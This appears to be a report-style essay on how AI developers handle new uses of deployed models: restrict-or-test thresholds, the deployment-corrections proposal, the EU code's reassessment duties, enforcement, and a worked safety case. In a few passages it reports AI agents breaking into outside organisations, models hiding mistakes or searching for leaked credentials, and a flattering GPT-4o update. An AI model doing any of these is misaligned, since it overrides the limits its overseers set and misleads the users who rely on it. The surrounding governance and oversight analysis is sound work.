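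This fits the finding that an option to go back reduces mourning, because Replika's customers were eventually able to go back, while this user could only hope to. Replika's users spent seven weeks not knowing whether the company would restore the old version or rule it out. After OpenAI gave way within a day in August, its customers had some reason to think protests would work again in February.

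People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, although they may have already been more ready to leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed prototypes that build on this finding, in which a cloud-shaped companion suggests an ending and reviews what the user has learned about dealing with other people. They offered the prototypes for discussion, and no major companion platform had introduced a deliberate ending of this kind.

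A developer can taper access over time, as Character.AI did, or by customer, as Replika did when it kept a feature for existing users but not for new ones. A daily limit would suit heavy users better if it started from each person's usual use and fell by, say, a quarter every week. The developer would also need to watch for people who became more distressed as their limit fell, and direct them to human help.

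Exporting chats lets people keep conversations that matter to them. Character.AI's bankruptcy notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), included instructions for downloading data or deleting an account, a link to a page of support resources, and a warning that the platform would close if no buyer came forward. But people can also use exported chats to rebuild a companion on another service. The user who kept reviving a lost companion worked from saved archives and letters.

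## Choosing a response: test first, restrict first or withdraw

A developer that discovers a new use usually has to respond before it knows whether the use is dangerous. It can let the use continue while it runs tests, restrict the use until the tests are finished, or withdraw the feature or model. A sudden restriction can hurt users badly, as it did at Replika. But a lot of harm can build up before a company acts, as happened with Grok's image editing.

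### The deployment-corrections proposal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) takes the methods computer-security teams use to handle break-ins and adapts them for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the responses it proposes also suit milder problems.

| Type of correction | Examples |
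|---|---|
| Limits on users | block certain people or groups, or serve only an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | cap the number of prompts per hour, users or applications |
| Limits on features | reset sessions, filter replies, train the model out of a dangerous skill |
| Limits on uses | forbid high-stakes applications, offer a narrower model, cut off its tools |
| Shutdown | take the model off the market, switch it off, destroy it |

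Microsoft's limits on Bing combined a session reset with a daily cap. In one of the proposal's hypothetical scenarios, a company lowers the number of prompts users can send per hour but exempts customers such as emergency services.

Developers have withdrawn systems before. Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. Other companies had not had time to build either one into their products. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate longer before withdrawing a model that many customers have built on.

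Most of the proposal covers work done before anything goes wrong. The developer lists plausible dangers, sets a trigger for each and writes a plan that gives named people the power to act. With customers who could not cope with a sudden outage, it agrees on a fallback such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Its contracts should allow for restrictions, because a promise of constant service could lead it to restore a dangerous model too early. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that none of this works without continuous logging and monitoring.

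The plan also has to work at any hour. In another scenario, the head of the security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, because the plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, and under a rule like Toyota's, any one of those testers could have blocked it.

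### Triggers, deadlines and who decides

By 2026 the largest developers had published rules for some of these decisions, mostly for extreme risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers dangers such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment if a change in use materially increases the risk. When OpenAI approves a model, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for approval might no longer hold, which is close to writing triggers in advance.

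OpenAI has a separate incident plan for a broader range of problems. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the reported problem is a safety incident, rate its severity, contain it and look for the cause. The framework sets no deadline for restricting a use.

OpenAI does have deadlines for telling the public when its models misbehave, for example by hiding mistakes or searching for leaked credentials. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company allows six business days if a case is ready to publish, 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and longer if it is complex. Any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. But a flag only starts a review, and the procedure covers misbehaving models, not people finding new uses for them.

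For the most serious risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a group of internal leaders recommend safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes checking logs for new uses, or "emerging user adoption patterns". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated" after post-market monitoring, which means collecting safety information about a product once it is on sale. The framework sets no deadline for updates, and an unnamed "appropriate governance function" reviews major changes. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind could respond to a dangerous capability by pausing deployment until it had adequate safeguards. The matching passage in the 2026 version no longer lists that option, although the company still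 requires a review before release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgment.

Anthropic has committed to reporting every three to six months on the risks of all its public models and its reasons for continuing to offer them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This makes the company explain its decisions, but three months is far too long to wait in a case like Grok's image editing.

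These rules leave a lot to judgment, and Anthropic's now leave more than they used to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the same revision, expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. A fixed trigger is harder to argue with when a product is making money, but it works only for dangers that somebody foresaw, so it can't be relied on for unexpected uses. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want automatic triggers for fast, well-understood dangers, and general severity levels that let staff act on anything else.

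### When to restrict during a test

Suppose a developer finds 10,000 people a day asking its chatbot how to manage an elderly parent's medicines. It suspects that the answers lead to dosing mistakes, and a proper test will take two weeks. Blocking the questions would cost users $10,000 a day in lost benefit. If the suspicion is right, two people a day come to harm. (All the numbers are invented.)

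B is the benefit lost per day, H is the harm per day from a dangerous use, and p is the probability that the use is dangerous.

- Restricting for the two weeks costs 14 × B, whatever the test finds.
- Leaving the use open costs 14 × H if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe, so the expected cost is 14 × p × H.

Restricting is better when 14 × p × H is greater than 14 × B. The 14 cancels out, so this is true whenever p is greater than B/H. A longer test increases the loss from making the wrong choice, but it doesn't change which choice is right.

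Severity changes the threshold enormously.

| What a dosing mistake causes | Cost per case | Harm per day | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day of nausea | $1,000 | $2,000 | never |
| A night in hospital | $20,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
| A lasting injury | $500,000 | $1 million | 1% |
| A death | $10 million | $20 million | 0.05% |

If the worst outcome is nausea, the developer should leave the use open during the test even if it is certain of the fault, because the answers do more good than harm. If people could die, a one-in-2,000 chance of the fault is enough to justify restricting the use. A developer that leaves the use open has implicitly decided that the expected harm (p × H) is smaller than the benefit (B), even though many people will dislike weighing a death this way.

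A narrower restriction lowers the threshold. Suppose the chatbot refuses only questions about doses, which costs users $2,000 a day and prevents 90% of the harm. If the harm is a night in hospital, the threshold falls from 25% to about 6%. O'Brien and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without this calculation, recommending a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering replies and a high one for shutdown.

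### What else should change the decision

A developer usually has to guess p, but a little reading can improve the guess. Suppose one in 20 suspicious clusters turns out to be dangerous. Staff spend a day reading 50 conversations and find a mistake that is five times as common in dangerous clusters as in harmless ones. That raises p from 5% to about 21%, which justifies the narrow restriction if the harm is a night in hospital, but not the full block. If the harm might be death, 5% was already far above the threshold, and the developer should restrict use before anyone starts reading.

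Growth in use matters when harm grows faster than benefit. If the number of people asking about medicines doubles, both usually double and the threshold stays the same. Use of Grok's image editing rose sharply within days, and much of the harm fell on people in the photographs, who got nothing from the feature. A developer in this situation has to weigh harm against benefit again every day or so.

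A restriction may do damage that remains after the developer lifts it, as the grief of Replika users suggests. The calculation so far leaves this out. If the block also did $140,000 of one-off damage, the threshold for a night in hospital would rise from 25% to 50%. The length of the test would then matter, because a four-week test would spread that damage over more days of prevented harm and lower the threshold to 37.5%.

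Blocked users may also take the same questions to a rival chatbot. If half of them do, and the rival is just as useful and just as faulty, the restriction takes away half as much benefit and prevents half as much harm, so the threshold doesn't change. The threshold rises if the rival is worse. It also rises if the dangerous users are the most determined to get around the block, as criminals often are, because the block then mostly stops honest users. Google DeepMind treats the existence of equally capable, less protected models as evidence that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but two companies could each cite the other's model as a reason to leave the same use open.

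Withdrawing a model removes all its uses, so the lost benefit is normally much larger than with a restriction. Withdrawal makes most sense when the fault affects the whole model and a good substitute exists. The flattering GPT-4o update roughly met both conditions. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it doesn't know whether they share the fault.

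### Restricting until the tests are done

The main argument for restricting first is that a developer can restore access later but cannot undo a death. Waiting also exposes people to a risk that the developer suspects but they don't know about.

Developers already accept this reasoning for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests supported that conclusion.

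The company had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It then delayed its largest planned training run while it did smaller experiments. These examples show that a developer can slow down on incomplete evidence. They are weaker support for restricting a product that people already use, because Astra had no public users who could lose anything.

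Drug trials are a closer parallel. When a volunteer falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can halt the trial before anyone knows whether the drug was to blame. O'Brien and colleagues mention that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials this way during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Testing before restricting

People who would rather test first argue that early signals are often wrong. There is good evidence for this, including the false alarms from Anthropic's clustering tool and detectors, and the poor record of OpenAI's hard prompts at predicting real failures. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore all alarms, or lead a company to withdraw a model unnecessarily.

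The other argument is that temporary restrictions tend to stay in place. Whoever lifts one takes the blame if something then goes wrong, but not for the benefits users miss while it remains. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its paused trials. Even in the proposal's invented scenario, the company takes several months to lift its limit on prompts.

Chatbot companies have differed in how far they reversed their restrictions. Microsoft began to relax Bing's limits within a week, while Replika reversed its change only for existing customers. Character.AI has kept its restriction on teenagers but never called it temporary. Nobody seems to have counted how often temporary restrictions remain after the reason for them has gone.

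Suppose that, in the medicine example, the block stays for another eight weeks after a clean test. The loss from restricting is then 14 × B, plus another 56 × B if the use was safe. The threshold for restricting first rises from 25% to about 63% if the harm is a night in hospital, and from 1% to about 5% if it is a lasting injury. So the worry that a block will outlast a clean test is a strong reason to test first when the harm is moderate and a weak one when it is severe. An expiry date would help, because someone would have to argue for keeping the restriction instead of for lifting it. It would be a bad idea for the worst dangers, where O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for putting a model back into service.

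### What the company stands to lose

In practice, the company doesn't bear most of B or H. It bears the lost sales, lawsuits and bad publicity, which can make it more or less likely to restrict the use.

O'Brien and colleagues say a developer might delay acting because of lost income, broken customer products and legal claims, and because its customers may move to a less careful competitor. Safeguards also cost money after the emergency is over. OpenAI's new monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). To reduce these pressures, the 2023 proposal suggests penalties for companies that fail to withdraw a dangerous model, and a mutual insurance fund, like those of shipowners, to cover part of the losses of companies that withdraw one.

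A company can also overreact for commercial reasons. Once a use is in the news, a broad ban is quick and easy to announce, and the users it hurts may be few or too embarrassed to complain. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide after an order that applied only to Italy. A ban may also be cheaper for the company than finding out which users were at risk.

The person who makes the decision should not also be responsible for the product's growth or its press coverage. If the possible harm is severe, it is generally better to restrict the use early, as narrowly as possible, and start testing at once. For mild harms, it is generally better to leave people alone until there is more evidence than a suspicion.

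### Models that people can download

These responses depend on the developer still being able to control access. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can take down the download page or publish a safer version, but it can't recall existing copies or make anyone switch. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can likewise run the model and remove its safeguards.

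Companies that rent out computers may still have some control. Most large-scale AI services run in big data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the owners could help trace a harmful service and shut it down. The owners would need to know what their customers were running, which raises privacy problems, and they could do nothing about a small model on somebody's laptop.

Downloadable models can also weaken the restrictions on closed ones. In another of the proposal's scenarios, people use a leaked model to write attacks that get past a closed model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer eventually withdraws the closed model from everyone, including approved customers, because attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

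The developer of a downloadable model, then, can do little to restrict its use during a test. If the medicine chatbot were downloadable and a test confirmed the dosing mistakes, the developer could warn people and offer a better version, but anyone who kept the old one would still get the same answers. The developer therefore has to allow for unforeseen uses before it publishes the weights.

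## The European code: when a risk justification must be redone

Most developers' own rules set no deadline for responding to a new use. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, goes somewhat further. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, and to reassess those risks if a change in how people use the model seriously weakens the explanation. This is probably the clearest written duty to revisit a safety argument because a model's use has changed.

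### Who has to follow it

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it accompanies, is binding. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly, large-scale harms that arise from those models' abilities. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

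Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* expected its duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter covers models rather than the products built on them, so a companion app that runs on another company's model would normally fall outside it.

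The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### From monitoring to a new assessment

Before releasing a model, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also include the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, known in safety cases as context assumptions.

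Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor its model after release, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching public forums for patterns of use, and analysing prompts and replies in ways that protect privacy, as Anthropic's clustering tool is meant to do. The company can choose its methods, but it must monitor the model inside its own products. It must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already met the chapter's conditions.

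Under Measure 7.6, the company has to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People's use of the model, or the products that include it, have changed materially, or will do so.
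- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier tests or risk assessment were materially inaccurate.

The third example covers a change in use even if the model has stayed the same and nobody has been hurt.

Measure 1.2 requires the company to do a full new assessment, not just edit the report. The company must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to offer the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

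### How quickly the company must act

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company learns that changed use has undermined its justification | update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | finish the assessment and report before releasing the change |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | update the report at least every six months, with exceptions |
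| The company has approved an updated report | give it to the AI Office within five business days |

A company can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than an approved reference model. It can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. (Affordances are, roughly, what the model's tools and settings allow it to do.)

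That last exception is awkward because people can start using a model differently even when the model hasn't changed. If the company has overlooked the change in use, the six-month rule may not require it to look again. The AI Office could argue that a large change in use counts, since an appendix lists the number of users under "affordances and other systemic risk sources", but the wording is unclear.

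The five-day deadline is also less strict than it looks, because it starts only once the company has approved the update internally. To help a company put a model on the market, the AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one.

The chapter sets no fixed deadline for reassessing a use that might lead to death or serious harm to health, but it does set deadlines for reporting such incidents. A company normally has 10 days to report a death once it learns that its model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health.

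### A coding model in the laboratory

Suppose a company releases a model for programmers. Its Model Report gives two reasons why the risk of a biological attack is acceptable. The model did too badly on biology tests to help a novice much, and few of its users do laboratory work, so basic biology filters are enough. The report lists widespread laboratory use as a condition under which this justification would fail.

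At first, 0.1% of conversations are about experiments. Eight months later, after another firm releases a popular plug-in that connects the model to laboratory software, the share is 6%. The company's clustering tool shows that scientists are asking the model to plan experiments and work out why the last one failed.

The condition listed in the report has now occurred, so the company has grounds for an update even without evidence that somebody is making a weapon. If the company had not listed that condition, the changes in use and in connected products could still require an update.

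The company can probably keep its earlier results on cyberattacks, but has to reassess the biological risk. The old test may have consisted of single questions, whereas the scientists give the model their results and ask what to try next. A better test would measure how far people with little training get on a harmless stand-in task, with and without the model and the plug-in. If the risk is too high, the company could let only vetted laboratories use the model for the most dangerous topics while it builds better filters.

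If the assessment takes ten weeks and senior staff take another three to approve the report, the AI Office could receive it 14 weeks after the company noticed the change. The chapter is unclear on whether the company may rely on its old finding of acceptable risk in the meantime, but with a harm this severe, the company should restrict the riskiest requests at once.

If the company had built the plug-in itself, giving the model new tools would probably count as a deliberate change. If that change undermined the justification, the company would have to finish the assessment before release. Because the other firm built the plug-in, the company only has to finish within a reasonable time, although the danger is the same.

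### What counts as "material"

The chapter's glossary defines "use" and "appropriate" but not "material". It gives no threshold, such as a percentage or number of users, so the company is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to be material. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that compliance still depends partly on companies' own criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' safety decisions visible without dictating them, including what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing.

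A numerical threshold would be hard to choose. A rise in relationship advice from 1% to 10% of conversations would be important, but when the risk is biological weapons, a few dozen capable people could matter more than a million students asking about photosynthesis.

Whether the company must redo its justification also depends on how it originally argued that the risk was acceptable. If the coding model's report had relied only on the model's poor biology scores, the arrival of thousands of scientists would undermine it less. The chapter encourages such arguments, because Measure 4.1 requires companies to define their levels of systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. An argument that holds for any user is stronger than one that depends on who uses the model, provided the tests are good. But those tests also involve assumptions about use, such as which tools people will connect and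 how long they will keep trying.

The code's wording seems broader than OpenAI's promise to reassess when a change in use materially increases the risk, because a new use can undermine a justification before anyone knows whether the risk has risen. In the laboratory example, when the company discovers the scientists, it has a reason to stop relying on part of its argument but no evidence of greater danger.

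The AI Office could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on Measure 7.6 that works through examples of changed use. The guidance could resemble the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the part of the chapter on who inside a company is responsible for risk and includes a detailed checklist.

### Harms that may not be systemic

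The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the suggested areas include public mental health and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

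Criminals' use of Claude to break into organisations fits the cyberattack category well. ChatGPT has so many conversations with suicidal users that they might qualify as a risk to public mental health, though OpenAI could argue that much weaker chatbots can do the same harm.

The chapter is harder to apply to Grok's editing of photographs to undress people, even though xAI signed it, because older apps could already make such images. The Commission is instead investigating X under the Digital Services Act. Flattering relationship advice probably doesn't count as harmful manipulation, which the chapter describes as strategic and aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. The procedure would suit many of the new uses developers have found, but it may legally apply to only a few.

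### What the public can see, and California's law

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, except anything that national security law requires the company to remove. Each update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish no more than a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can also remove commercially sensitive details from the summary. A company could therefore reopen its justification because of a new use without the public finding out.

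California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that the governor signed in September 2025, makes more information public but treats changed use differently. As enacted, it requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not require a new report when only the use of a model changes.

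Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. They regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, but not from customers' use. Developers must report critical safety incidents too. In the laboratory example, none of these duties would require the company to reassess the model when the scientists arrived, though its own framework might.

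### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful because employees may know about a new use long before it appears in a report.

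Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The last is close to Measure 3.5, although a company could monitor use carefully and still decide that no change was material.

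The best-known cases concern the models' own behaviour. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the office had found that the documents both companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That dispute matters less for new uses of a released model, because the model is clearly on the market.

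On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Checking whether companies have missed a change in use takes people who can read long technical reports and compare them with what is happening in the market. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. They also wanted a separate team to follow frontier AI developments, because the office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

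There is no well-known public example of a company updating a Model Report because people had begun to use its model differently. Companies may have sent the AI Office such updates without publishing them.

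## A worked safety case: new usage as a reason for doubt

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant to adults, some of whom talk to it about suicide. Before launch, the company writes a safety case for these crisis conversations. Eight months later, its analysts find that far more of them are long. With a good safety case, the company can tell which of its conclusions have lost their support and which it can keep. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

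### The claims and what supports them

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies the claim. The case also lists the company's assumptions about context.

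| Part of the case | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for adults in a suicidal crisis | the claims about bad replies and staff review |
| Bad replies | At most 2% of crisis conversations go wrong | the two claims below, plus the context assumption |
| Short conversations | About 1% go wrong | 19 failures in 1,900 test conversations |
| Long conversations | About 10% go wrong | 10 failures in 100 test conversations |
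| Staff review | Staff read every flagged conversation within a day | records from a trial |
| Context assumption | About 5% of crisis conversations are long | a sample of chats with the previous model |

A conversation goes wrong if at least one reply breaks the company's written rules for talking to people in crisis. A long conversation is one with more than 50 messages.

The argument for the 2% claim uses a weighted average. If 95% of conversations are short and have a 1% failure rate, and 5% are long and have a 10% failure rate, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, which is below the 2% limit.

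### When long conversations become common

After eight months, 30% of crisis conversations are long, perhaps because the company has added a voice mode. The model is the same and still fails in 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones. But its overall failure rate is now 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10%, or 3.7%. Out of every 100,000 crisis conversations, it fails in 3,700 instead of 1,450.

A long conversation is nine percentage points more likely to go wrong than a short one, so each additional percentage point of long conversations adds 0.09 points to the overall failure rate. That rate reaches 2% when about 11% of conversations are long. The company could have calculated the 11% figure before launch and stated in the safety case that its argument would fail at that point.

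The change also makes uncertainty in the evidence matter more. Ten failures in 100 long conversations could come from a true failure rate between about 5% and 18%. This hardly mattered when long conversations were rare, since even a rate of 18% would have kept the total at 1.85%. With 30% long conversations, the same uncertainty puts the total between 2.2% and 6%. The company can be fairly sure that it has exceeded its limit, but it doesn't know by how much.

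The number of failures can grow even when the failure rate stays within its limit. If the number of crisis conversations doubled and the mix stayed the same, twice as many would go wrong, but the 2% claim would still be true. A company that cares about total harm also needs a limit on the number of bad conversations.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. Safety engineers distinguish three kinds:

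- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, a random sample of recent crisis conversations shows that 3.7% went wrong.
- An undermining defeater is a fault in the evidence. The grader may have missed bad replies that a psychiatrist would have caught.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. The test results are accurate, but they don't justify the conclusion.

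A finding about usage can be any of these. At first, the finding that 30% of crisis conversations are long is an undercutting defeater. The tests were sound, but the 1.45% average is based on a mix of conversations that has since changed. Once the company redoes the calculation, it also has a reason to think the 2% claim is false. The analysts might then discover that the original 5% figure came from a sample that left out the phone app, where people talk longest. In that case the evidence was faulty from the start, the assistant may have exceeded the limit on the day it launched, and any other safety case that relied on the same sample is also in doubt.

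Sometimes the company cannot calculate the risk. Suppose the analysts find that many of the people in crisis are 15 years old. The company has tested the assistant only with adults, so it has no failure rate for teenagers. It also has no evidence that they are at greater risk, but its safety argument doesn't cover them. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the presumption that a system is unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. By that standard, the company has to show that the assistant is safe for teenagers, even if critics haven't shown that it is dangerous.

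Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sort defeaters more finely, so that reviewers can use the categories as a checklist. They searched two decades of research for published safety arguments that included defeaters, and found only six arguments in ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They derived seven broad categories from these arguments. A change in how people use a system fits best among the "contextual" defeaters, which arise when assumptions do not hold where the system operates and can affect both claims and evidence. Another category covers doubts about evidence, for example because data drift over time or tests left out some conditions.

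In one of their examples of bad reasoning, somebody measures how much battery power a drone uses on two one-minute flights and concludes that it has enough for an eight-minute flight. A developer who tests a chat assistant in short conversations and then approves it for long ones makes the same mistake.

Gohar and colleagues tried the taxonomy on one new safety case, for a system that decides whether a drone may fly based on its mission, the weather and the operator's qualifications. They have not tested it on a chatbot. They acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a list drawn from past cases may miss new kinds of risk.

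### Getting back below 2%

The company can make long conversations safer, have fewer of them, or do some of each.

| Share of conversations that are long | Failure rate in long conversations | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (at launch) | 10% | 1.45% |
| 30% (now) | 10% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 11% | 10% | 2% |
| 17% | 7% | 2% |

Retraining the model to cut failures in long conversations from 10% to 4.3% would let people talk for as long as they do now. But the company would need a much larger test to show that the retraining had worked. If the new model failed in 3 out of 100 long conversations, the company could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 7.6%. With 21 failures in 700, which is also 3%, that limit would fall to about 4.3%.

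A limit on length, like the one Microsoft put on Bing, works sooner. To reduce long conversations from 30% of the total to 11%, the company would have to cut short about 63% of them. This assumes that a conversation cut short is as safe as any other short one, which is doubtful. People who talk for hours in a crisis may be in deeper trouble than people who leave after ten messages, and the assistant may handle them worse from the start. If their shortened conversations went wrong 3% of the time instead of 1%, the company would have to reduce long conversations to about 6% of the total. The interruption would also hurt some people, and others would start again in a new chat.

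The company could also raise its limit from 2% to 4%, which would make the safety case hold again without making anyone safer. New research showing that the old limit was needlessly strict, for example, could be a good reason to change it, but failing to meet the limit is not.

### Tracing the change through the case

The revision has four steps.

1. Mark the assumption about the mix of conversations as broken, with the date and the new data.
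2. Find every claim that relies on it.
3. For each of those claims, add evidence, narrow the claim or withdraw it.
4. Record the decision, the reasons for it, who made it and what would reopen it.

A written case helps most at the second step. The claim about bad replies obviously depends on the mix of short and long conversations, but so does the claim about staff review, which isn't about the model at all. Suppose the assistant's classifiers flag 1,000 conversations a day, and staff need two minutes to read a short one and 20 minutes to read a long one. Review would take about 48 hours of staff time a day if 5% of the flagged conversations were long, and about 123 hours if 30% were. A team that could just manage the old load would fall behind within a day, and people in danger would wait longer for somebody to notice.

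The claim that 1% of short conversations go wrong doesn't depend on the mix of short and long conversations, so the company can keep it after checking that the short ones are still the same kind as before. For example, if people with the most complicated problems have moved to long conversations, the short ones may have become safer.

In the third step, the company might hire more reviewers, run a new trial and keep the claim about staff review. It might narrow the claim about bad replies to conversations of up to 50 messages. But narrowing a claim protects users only if the company also changes the product. If the assistant still replies after the fiftieth message, users face the same risk as before, and the safety case no longer covers the most dangerous part of the conversation.

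If neither repair works, the company has to withdraw the claim about bad replies. The top claim then loses one of its two supports, and the company can no longer justify offering the assistant to people in crisis. It could send them straight to a human service instead, or take the product down.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, sketches a safety case with an expiry condition of this sort. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts around a model, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the developer has used up that margin, it must prepare a new case. This condition concerns the model's capabilities, but a developer could write a similar one about how people use the model, such as "this case lapses if more than 11% of crisis conversations are long".

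### A card for each doubt

Companies lose track of doubts when staff leave or when one team builds a system and another maintains it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording these doubts. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and arranged the form around six questions. Each card also has a number, version, date and status, such as open or mitigated. The company in the example might fill in its card like this.

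| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | The claim that at most 2% of crisis conversations go wrong. Source: a usage cluster found in month eight |
| Why does it matter? | The calculation assumed 5% long conversations, and the share is now 30%. Severity: high |
| Who raised and reviewed it? | Two usage analysts and a psychiatrist |
| When does it arise? | After release, since the launch of voice mode |
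| Where does it apply? | Adults, voice and text, more than 50 messages |
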